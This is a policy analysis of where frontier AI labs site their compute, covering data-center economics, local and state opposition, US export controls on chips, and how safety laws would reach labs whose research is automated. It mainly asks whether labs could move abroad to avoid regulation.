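Most AI computing is still in the United States. The country had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, compared with 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana. Lawfare says most data-center construction is happening overseas, which may be true of data centers in general but is hard to reconcile with these figures for AI.

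Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years in each of ten countries to find out what makes a location attractive. The table gives their estimates of how much of its value, about $10 billion, a US site would lose from various changes.

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
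| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Local wages and land prices matter little because most of the spending is on chips and other equipment that cost about the same everywhere.

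The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a site there worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States. The US is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. The ranking closely follows the time from project approval to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the US would fall to fifth.

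Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their model is tentative. They built it mainly on public data, and 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. A more serious problem for the American ranking is that the 24-month count starts only once a project has its major permits and assumes a friendly state such as Texas. In 2026 permits became much harder to get, and Texas became less friendly.

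### Opposition in American towns and states

Local opposition was already holding up projects in 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted eight projects blocked and nine delayed between March and June of that year, together worth $98 billion, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The total for roughly the previous ten months was $64 billion. The rise partly reflects a building boom, which gave people more projects to oppose. Delayed projects may also still go ahead.

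On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

Ballotpedia's 41 is the best figure for election day, because it sorts the measures by type and came later than the 45 in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, which was published the morning after the vote, when some places had posted no results. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, gave 47 and called them all moratoriums. Ballotpedia's count for the whole year up to November 13 is also 47, with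 46 results in favor of limits, and four more votes were due in December (McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Few of these measures were outright bans, despite headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Bonatesta counts five full bans and twelve partial ones. Many of the limits apply above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, which rules out a frontier training site. A lab could still run research agents in buildings under the limit, but it would need 33 25-megawatt buildings to match the 824 megawatts planned for Abilene.

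The votes also covered only a few dozen places, and people probably organized them where opposition was already strong. In Ohio, which had more measures than any other state, voters passed limits by margins as large as 87% to 13%. Yet projects there that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A developer who loses in one Ohio township can try another, or another state. A statewide ban would be much harder to get around, and campaigners are now collecting signatures for an amendment to the Ohio constitution that would prohibit large data centers.

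State governments can do more to slow the industry, as Texas did in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott had spent months promoting the state to data-center companies. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to join the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power each project in the first group could have. Only 28 of 377 data-center companies had replied when the state's utility commission asked earlier about their water and power use (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

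The August order didn't cover sites that were outside ERCOT's territory or generated their own power. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but many other projects were unaffected, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that on September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. That closed much of the gap left by the August order, because sites that burn their own gas for power still need air permits.

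The agency started issuing permits again in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended, although some reports took the permits to mean that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects. Those projects had asked for 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and many will never be built. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. Even 66.4 gigawatts would be enough for about eighty sites the size of Abilene.

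The pause could soon become stricter. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott and becomes governor in January, promised during her campaign to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). New York already has a statewide moratorium, and Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support one. If Texas lost a year, the United States would lose much of the speed that put it second in the Carnegie ranking, unless other states could connect sites just as fast.

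### What other countries offer

The Gulf states offer speed and money. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, while an American project must deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Brookings adds that Gulf investors have used sovereign wealth to take stakes in AI infrastructure, which appeals to developers that rely on private capital. In May 2025 President Trump agreed deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia for large data centers, including what The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States. The think tank CNAS (2025) supported such partnerships, provided that safeguards keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

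War has made the Gulf less attractive for data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a UAE site would be worth 1.7% less than an American one if the war delays construction by six months and moderately raises insurance and shipping costs. With a year's delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, it would be worth 7.8% less and the UAE would fall to sixth place. They warn that good data on the war's effects is scarce.

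Finland and its Nordic neighbors have cool weather and plenty of low-carbon power. Finland does well in the Carnegie model, but it would overtake the United States only if American projects slowed. Malaysia attracts data centers with government support and a wait of under three years for a grid connection, and Lawfare mentions Kuala Lumpur as a place a company might choose on price. Both regions would probably suit research agents, since their work hardly depends on the distance to San Francisco.

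Britain shows that welcoming data centers does little to attract them if they can't get power. Slow grid connections are a plausible reason why OpenAI paused its main data-center project there but went ahead with its London research hub, since an office needs very little electricity. Britain could compete much better for OpenAI's researchers than for its data centers.

American labs are still building mostly at home. Anthropic's new venture with Macquarie and GIC, for example, will focus on the United States at first.

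A few companies want to avoid local opposition by putting data centers in orbit, where sunlight would power them. They would have to launch the chips, cool them without air or water, and do without easy repairs, so orbit is unlikely to hold much of a lab's compute soon. A lab would also still be subject to national law there. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. A lab might arrange for another country to register its satellites, as shipowners choose a flag, but only a country involved in the launch can register them, and an American company generally needs a US license to launch from anywhere.

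### How quickly new building could change the map

Existing data centers rarely move, and local opposition makes a move even less likely. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that when new sites are harder to approve, owners of finished ones face less competition and can charge higher rents. State law often protects approvals that an owner already has. The chips wear out or go out of date within three to six years, but the owner can replace them and keep using the same building and grid connection.

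New building is different, and at current growth rates it soon outweighs everything that came before. Suppose a lab has all its compute in the United States and its total capacity grows 2.5-fold each year (an invented but plausible rate). After three years it has 2.5³, or about 15.6 times what it started with, and 94% of that is new. If a share s of the new building goes abroad, the foreign share of the total is

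s × (1 − 1/2.5³) = 0.936s.

| Share of new building abroad | Foreign share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% | 47% |

A lab could therefore have nearly half its compute abroad within three years without closing any American sites. Its American capacity would also have grown about eightfold, so officials who looked only at American sites would see no sign that the lab was leaving.

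The table probably overstates how fast the lab could shift capacity abroad, because it assumes that the lab can redirect all its building from the first day. A new site takes about two years from approval even in the fastest countries, so most of what opens in the first two years is already under way somewhere. If the lab can redirect only the third year's building, which makes up 60% of the final total, the foreign share after three years is 12% or 30%. Slower growth would also lower the foreign share, to 14% or 35% if capacity grew 1.5-fold a year and the lab could redirect all new building. The lab could shift faster by renting foreign capacity that someone else has already built.

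### Power and permits, or AI safety rules?

So far, power and permits explain the pattern well. Ohio voters complained about electricity bills, noise, water and secrecy. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that Abbott asked developers about their finances, owners, power, water and effects on neighbors. None of the listed questions concerned what the AI models would do. A lab that moved its next site from Texas to Finland because of the freeze would be avoiding a grid queue, regardless of its views on AI safety law.

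Chen and colleagues find that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and tax incentives favor them. But those factors cover much more than AI safety rules, so the finding doesn't show whether companies respond to safety rules in particular. Labs have also had few strict safety rules to avoid, so the lack of moves to avoid them so far is weak evidence about what labs would do if a government made them prove safety before training.

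The Carnegie figures give a rough idea of when safety rules could start to affect where labs build. A safety review that kept a 100-megawatt US site idle for six months could change a lab's choice, because it would cost $353 million, about as much as the UAE's whole advantage over the United States. But most safety proposals would hold up a particular model or experiment, and the lab could use the chips for something else. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, other models made up for about 85% of the drop in use. If other work recovered 85% of a site's value during a year-long review, the cost of idle chips would fall from $543 million to about $80 million, less than half the cost of moderate server tariffs.

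The lab would still lose whatever the delayed model was worth, which could be far more. That gives it a reason to run the project elsewhere, and it doesn't need to build a new campus if it already has one abroad. A lab that builds foreign sites to get power sooner could later find it easier to avoid a safety rule, even if nobody planned the sites for that. Automation would make this easier still, because the lab could remotely direct agents running at the foreign site instead of sending researchers there.

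Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that host the infrastructure to have substantial influence over which safety evaluations developers must carry out. Brookings warns that a foreign government may be able to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that leaving would be expensive once a lab had built there. A government that can get a site running sooner can also set conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose fast approval for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. Starting a year sooner is worth over $500 million to a 100-megawatt site, so a government could probably add safety testing to those conditions and still attract the lab.

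## Could a lab leave with its chips, and could its government stop it?

An American lab that wanted to leave the country would have to take its chips or find others abroad, and the US government could make both very difficult. Most of the chips American labs use are in the United States, American companies own most of them, and nearly all contain American technology. Each of these facts gives the government a different kind of power.

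### Location, ownership and technology

A chip in Indiana is under American jurisdiction because it is in the United States. Sending it abroad counts as an export, even if its owner stays the same. The main rules on such shipments are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need a government license for which destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces them.

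Labs rent many of their chips, so it matters who owns them. Anthropic couldn't ship the chips it uses at New Carlisle anywhere, because they belong to Amazon. If Amazon put chips in Malaysia, the US government could still give Amazon orders, because the company and most of its business are American.

The government's widest power comes from the foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia may therefore need an American license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rules can still apply after the sale. Since November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data center may need a new authorization if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

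| Where the chips are | Who owns them | Technology | What the US government can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Amazon | American | The site, the owner and any export |
| Malaysia | An American company | American | The owner, new shipments and resale |
| Finland | A Finnish company | American | New shipments, resale and some uses |
| Finland | A Finnish company | No American technology | Nothing directly, though it could still put pressure on the lab's money and American business |

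### The chip supply chain

American companies such as Nvidia usually design the chips, using American design software. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones. It prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind, and uses American machines for other steps. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

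The United States can't make these chips alone, but it can stop other countries from supplying them, because the factories would struggle without American software and equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says that rules issued in December 2024 added controls on high-bandwidth memory and two more foreign direct product rules, all aimed at China. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies to every destination, and the government kept it when it rewrote the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

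Much of the chip supply also comes from one American company, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that it receives about 40% of the major cloud providers' capital spending and 80% of capital spending by other operators of AI infrastructure, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

Cutting off new chips would hurt a lab even if it kept the ones it had. Suppose its rivals' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the invented rate used earlier for new building. A lab that started level with them but could buy no more chips would have 40% of their capacity after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

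### The argument that a lab can't leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a lab's departure and probably would. It considers a lab that wants to escape the US government's influence altogether. Such a lab couldn't just rent chips from American cloud companies, and would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

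The president could stop the chips from leaving by changing the EAR, without a vote in Congress. The government has already used the EAR against the Chinese company Huawei. To stop the money, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This law lets a president facing an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab that left all its chips behind would still have to deal with foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, and the government could block those transactions. Violating either law can be a crime.

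Redwood Research also thinks a lab couldn't leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate and journalists would certainly notice. A frontier lab would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would risk punishment too.

A desperate lab could abandon its American assets and start again abroad. The government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. But Redwood Research expects such a lab to lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Chip manufacturers would refuse to supply it for fear of losing American equipment. Every major international bank does business in the United States, so the lab might struggle even to pay salaries. Its staff probably couldn't remember enough to compete with the labs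 that stayed.

The government would also need the political will to stop a lab from leaving. Redwood Research expects a frontier lab's departure to alarm officials and the public so much that the president would have to act, and compares it to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. In 2025 the White House called AI dominance a matter of national security, and the government has bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel to keep production in the US. Stopping a lab from leaving is also legally easier than nationalizing it, since a president can't seize private property without Congress.

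The argument is most convincing about chips, where the government has clear powers and has used them often. It is less convincing about IEEPA, which requires a threat from abroad, because an American company that decides to leave isn't obviously a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects courts to interpret that requirement broadly. Courts have ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood Research considers that case very different, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is a restriction.

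### Objections to the argument

Readers of the essay pointed out that the US government has let Nvidia sell chips to China and let American companies build data centers in the Middle East, so it might also let a lab leave. The author accepted this as weak evidence that officials could be more permissive than the essay assumed, but saw important differences. Chip sales earn money for American companies, and the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a lab that had left.

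Another reader doubted that the US government could stop people from leaving. Mistral, a French AI company founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, hires from American labs and buys American chips, and the government hasn't objected. If enough people left this way, a lab's talent could move abroad even if the company stayed. The author agreed that staff can probably leave, but said they can't take the lab's intellectual property, its money or enough chips with them. A sudden mass departure would also provoke a political reaction, which gradual moves to Mistral haven't done.

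Some readers thought a lab would have nowhere to go, because countries rich enough to host a frontier lab are usually either rivals of the United States or dependent on it. One reply was that a lab with near-human AI could make a country like Canada much more independent. But Washington would be least willing to let a lab leave once it had such a system, and before then the lab couldn't offer its host that independence.

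For safety rules, the most important objection is that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centers. The lab Redwood Research imagines wants to be free of American influence, and this move wouldn't achieve that. But a lab trying to avoid regulation only has to escape a particular rule. If the rule applies to companies based in the United States, moving its legal seat might be enough. If the rule applies to training on American soil, the lab could train abroad and leave everything else where it is. The president would have less reason to treat either step as a national emergency, although a government that had just passed a strict safety rule would presumably want to enforce it.

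### The law in December 2026

No export rule in force in December 2026 forbids an American lab from building abroad. The government came closest with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Redwood Research, it required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A lab whose capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, with 60% of the new capacity going abroad, would have broken that requirement after about two years.

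The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The new rule is mainly about China. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

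Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far less than a frontier lab uses. An American lab that moved to Canada or France wouldn't fall under this part of the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries.

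Another part of the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier files reports. An American lab can put chips in Malaysia without a license, but if it moved its headquarters to Singapore, its suppliers would need one for every new shipment to either country. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, so if officials feared that a lab was about to move to Finland, they could add Finland. Suppliers could then send the lab new chips there without a license only while it remained based in the United States.

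A lab's choice of Gulf host would matter too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception only for transactions among preapproved entities. The law firm also says that factories that make and package advanced chips need a license to hand over certain chips unless the government accepts the designer as approved or authorized. A designer can qualify as authorized only if it is based in Taiwan or a listed allied country. A lab that designed its own chips could keep its authorized status if it moved to one of those allied countries, but not if it moved to Israel, for example.

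Model weights have become legally easier to move because the November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule included for them. This weakens Redwood Research's claim that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal, at least for weights. The president could still try to block a transfer under IEEPA or write a new control, but either would have to happen before the lab copied the files.

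The government may also have gone further than the law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether the bureau has the authority for every part of its new rule. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't by late November. The bill will lapse unless the Senate acts before the new Congress starts in January 2027.

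If a lab moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting computing in the United States, the government might have to rely on IEEPA or on informal pressure on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to cut off its access, because the EAR's application to rented computing is open to challenge. Those companies would probably give in long before a court ruled.

The rule also shows that the executive branch can act quickly without Congress, though it may be slow to decide to. The rule took effect the day it was published, but it closed a gap that officials had left open since at least October 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes that unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about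 whether to issue the rule. Similar disagreement could help a lab move abroad gradually, while a sudden departure would probably unite the agencies against it.

### Trump's threat against foreign data centers

The day after the rule took effect, President Trump told reporters that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers in other countries. He then said they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he wouldn't let a proposed data center in Finland go ahead, and argued that China would otherwise take all the data centers. He gave no tax rate or date, and he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan, according to the Associated Press (2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

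A tax would be hard to introduce because only Congress can impose one (Tom's Hardware, *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, 2026), and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Trump didn't say which existing power he might use instead (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*, 2026), and the White House's summary of the briefing didn't explain how a restriction would work (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

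But he might not need a tax. The Commerce Department could require licenses for chips that American companies send to their own foreign sites, and then deny the licenses. That would go against the exemption it had just given American companies in five countries. Those companies would also lose customers abroad, since some governments insist that their data stay within their borders.

The threat had changed little by the following week. Riehl reports in *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada* that Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all have projects worth billions of dollars under way in Canada. The government of Alberta, which hopes to attract $100 billion of data centers, said it was waiting to see what happened. One Canadian AI executive and former government adviser expected the matter to fade after the big technology companies lobbied the White House. The National reported that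 some people in the Gulf saw an opportunity in Washington's unpredictability. But the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which will include a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners, is the kind of project Trump said he wanted to stop.

The episode supports Redwood Research's claim about political will, at least for this president. He reacted to companies that were only building abroad and had not proposed to leave. The episode is weaker evidence that the government would carry out such a threat.

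### Compute and capital

The policy writer Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), where he considered what a lab would need in its new home. The Pentagon had just moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors, and some Europeans hoped to persuade the company to relocate. Leicht describes frontier labs as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". He thought the Europeans were instead treating Anthropic as a software company whose engineers might prefer Paris to San Francisco.

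Europe had far too little computing power to offer Anthropic. The company was due to get about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips through Project Rainier, more than 17 times the roughly 57,000 AI chips in all the public supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint program. This comparison ignores differences in how powerful the chips are. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had got no further than a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" wouldn't open before 2028. Even if Europe started building for Anthropic immediately, the American sites already under construction would be finished much earlier.

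"Thin wrappers" was an exaggeration in 2026, when labs were competing fiercely for a few researchers, but automation would make it more accurate. In the earlier example of a lab where AI supplied 80% of the research labor, losing half the compute reduced research effort by about 45%. Pleasant offices and generous visas would be worth less to such a lab than to one that depends on its staff.

Leicht's other reason was capital. Anthropic wanted to list its shares before OpenAI to attract investors eager to own a frontier AI company. If it had moved, it would have had to reassure those investors and start again on a smaller stock exchange, perhaps with a disappointing listing in London in late 2027.

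Anthropic stayed, and on November 19, 2026, it became the first frontier AI company to list its shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the $81.3 billion stock-market debut was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. OpenAI may follow in 2027.

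The listing is over, so its timing no longer keeps Anthropic in the United States, but the company's need for more money still does. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Together these sums cover only about a fifth of the $518 billion Anthropic plans to spend on computing and infrastructure. The rest will have to come from revenue, borrowing or more share sales, and a fight with Washington could damage all three.

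The private sale also ties the company's funding to its chips, because its new investors include the American companies that design its chips and rent it computing power. Automation would do little to loosen this tie, since a lab that replaced researchers with agents would probably spend everything it saved on salaries, and more, on compute.

### Moving gradually

Leicht thinks it would be good for the world if a sizeable minority of labs' computing power, business and cooperation with governments were in allied democracies instead of the United States, and he believes this could happen step by step. Allied governments could offer labs contracts for public administration and national security, money from pension funds, low corporate taxes and quick permits for data centers and power plants. Some of these countries also have companies that are essential to the chip supply chain and could give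 friendly labs early access to new equipment.

He also wants these governments to relax copyright and data-protection law, so that a lab could train models there as freely as in the United States. Otherwise the lab might operate in Europe only to serve customers and keep its most valuable work at home. This part of his proposal comes closest to regulatory arbitrage, because it would let labs choose which jurisdiction to train in.

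A lab that followed this route would gain some protection from Washington but would answer to more governments. Leicht supports the policy because it would give hosts power over labs. If a group of allies hosted 10% of the world's computing power for running models, they could threaten to switch it off, which would drive up prices everywhere. A host could also close a data center if the lab broke a contract to supply its latest model.

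Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to provoke a substantial backlash. Leicht partly agrees, because he thinks the plan would fail if Washington saw it as an attempt to take away its labs. He would present it as foreign investment in American companies and let the US government limit what could move. Gradual expansion is therefore feasible mainly while the US government tolerates it. Within a few days in November 2026, one part of the government exempted American companies from licenses in five countries and the president threatened to punish companies for building in any country at all, so it is still unclear whether Redwood Research or Leicht is right.

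### What China did about Manus

China's treatment of Manus is the best recent example of a government resisting an exit. China blocked the company's sale to Meta months after it had moved to Singapore. It could still act after the move because it had power over the parent company and, reportedly, over two of the cofounders.

The US government can also block a foreign takeover on national-security grounds, but that power may not help against a lab that moves abroad under the same owners. The government would struggle to stop Americans from traveling abroad unless it had a criminal case against them. But the US has control over advanced chips, and Beijing had no equivalent. Manus could rent computing power from Singapore without asking China, whereas a frontier lab anywhere would find it hard to avoid American suppliers.

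If agents had written most of Manus's product, Beijing would have had a weaker argument about Chinese talent, but possibly just as strong an argument about Chinese technology.

### Controls that depend on people, and controls that depend on chips

Automation would change how well some of these controls work. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, inferred from the arguments above.

| Control | If the lab needed far fewer people | If it could buy good chips made without American technology |
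|---|---|---|
| Noticing that staff are leaving | Weaker | No change |
| Keeping key people in the country | Stronger, where the law allows it | No change |
| Refusing to let existing chips leave | Stronger, because chips matter more | Weaker, because the lab could replace them |
| Cutting off new chips | Stronger, because chips matter more | Much weaker |
| Freezing money and blocking transactions | Little change | Slightly weaker |
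| Restricting model weights, if the government brought that back | More important | More important |

Redwood Research's argument about secrecy depends heavily on how many people leave. A move by 3,000 researchers would be impossible to hide, but 30 could leave over a few months and look like the trickle to Mistral. They would also need to remember less, because more of the lab's know-how would be in files. If those files included the weights of a model that could do research, they would also take the lab's most productive means of doing research.

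They would still need somewhere to run the model. A stolen or transferred model could do some research on rented chips, but a group with a few thousand chips would fall behind a lab with a million. Redwood Research adds that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared without a large training run. With a smaller staff, the government would also have fewer people to watch. If 30 people understood how to direct the agents, officials could know all of them by name.

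Chips from outside American control would change much more. The government's power to cut off a lab abroad depends on factories that need American software and equipment and on companies that want to do business in the United States. A manufacturer that needed neither could ignore an American order. The government could still freeze the lab's accounts and stop existing chips from leaving its territory. But a lab that had already built and raised money abroad would no longer have to fear losing its chip supply.

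No supply of frontier chips outside American control exists on the scale a leading lab needs. Building one would require replacements for American design software and manufacturing equipment, and lithography and memory from companies that didn't follow American rules. China is trying harder than any other country to build all of this. A lab that relied on Chinese chips to escape Washington would depend on Beijing instead, which has already shown that it will use its power over a technology company that has moved abroad.

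## Which safety laws would still reach a lab whose research is automated?

Moving helps a lab avoid a law only if it changes the fact that made the law apply. If a law covers every company that sells AI in California, a lab that sells there can't avoid it by moving its researchers to Nevada or its chips to Norway. If the law covers only training runs inside California, many labs are already outside it because their largest data centers are in other states.

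The table shows which moves would free a lab from each kind of trigger, if it left everything else where it was.

| Trigger | Move the staff | Move the machines | Move the legal seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling in a market | No | No | No |
| Developing or running a model in a territory | Only if no machines there do the work | Only if no staff there do the work | No |
| Being based in a territory | Only if headquarters count | No | Only if incorporation counts |
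| Size of the company | No | No | No |
| Location of the chips | No | Yes | No |
| Duties on the cloud provider | No | Only to a provider the law can't reach | No |

Size alone never brings a company under a law, since the law also requires some link between the company and the territory. Automation matters most for the second row. A lab with thousands of researchers in several cities probably develops each model partly in all of them, while a lab with a few dozen could choose which places are involved in developing a particular model.

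### Three state laws and the AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they share the same core regulatory template. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

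The laws differ in how they connect a lab to the state. SB 53 has no territorial clause, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained a frontier model, so read literally, it would cover a lab in Paris. In practice, a court needs some connection between the company and California, and California courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct wholly outside the state. The law clearly reaches a lab with offices in San Francisco, but it is less clear how much of it would apply to a lab that did all its work in Texas and merely sold to Californians.

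The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more explicit, applying only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this narrower scope may help the law survive legal challenges.

Illinois combines the two approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before final passage, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The bill's other duties, like California's, have no territorial clause.

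The EU's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model qualifies if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has these capabilities. As adopted in 2024, these rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

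| Law | What brings a lab under it | Treatment of internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties for systemic risk | Unclear for a model the lab never releases |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Framework must cover it; summaries of risk assessments go to the state, by default every three months |
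| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, for those models only |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a filing to develop, deploy or operate in Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

### Research by unreleased models

A law that applies only once a model is sold or released might not cover automated research at all, even if the lab never moved, because the lab may do that research with models it hasn't released. Anthropic's staff already use internal models for research.

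Automation also makes a given delay in oversight matter more. Suppose a lab uses each model internally for four months before releasing it. Regulators who see only released models are always four months behind. If automation doubles the pace of research, those four months contain as much progress as eight months did before. A lab could also skip a release and use the unreleased model to build its successor.

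The AI Act is the most exposed to this problem. As adopted, it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could cite the recital to argue for or against applying the duties to an unreleased frontier model that does research. A lab might also struggle to call that research inessential if it produces the next model the lab sells.

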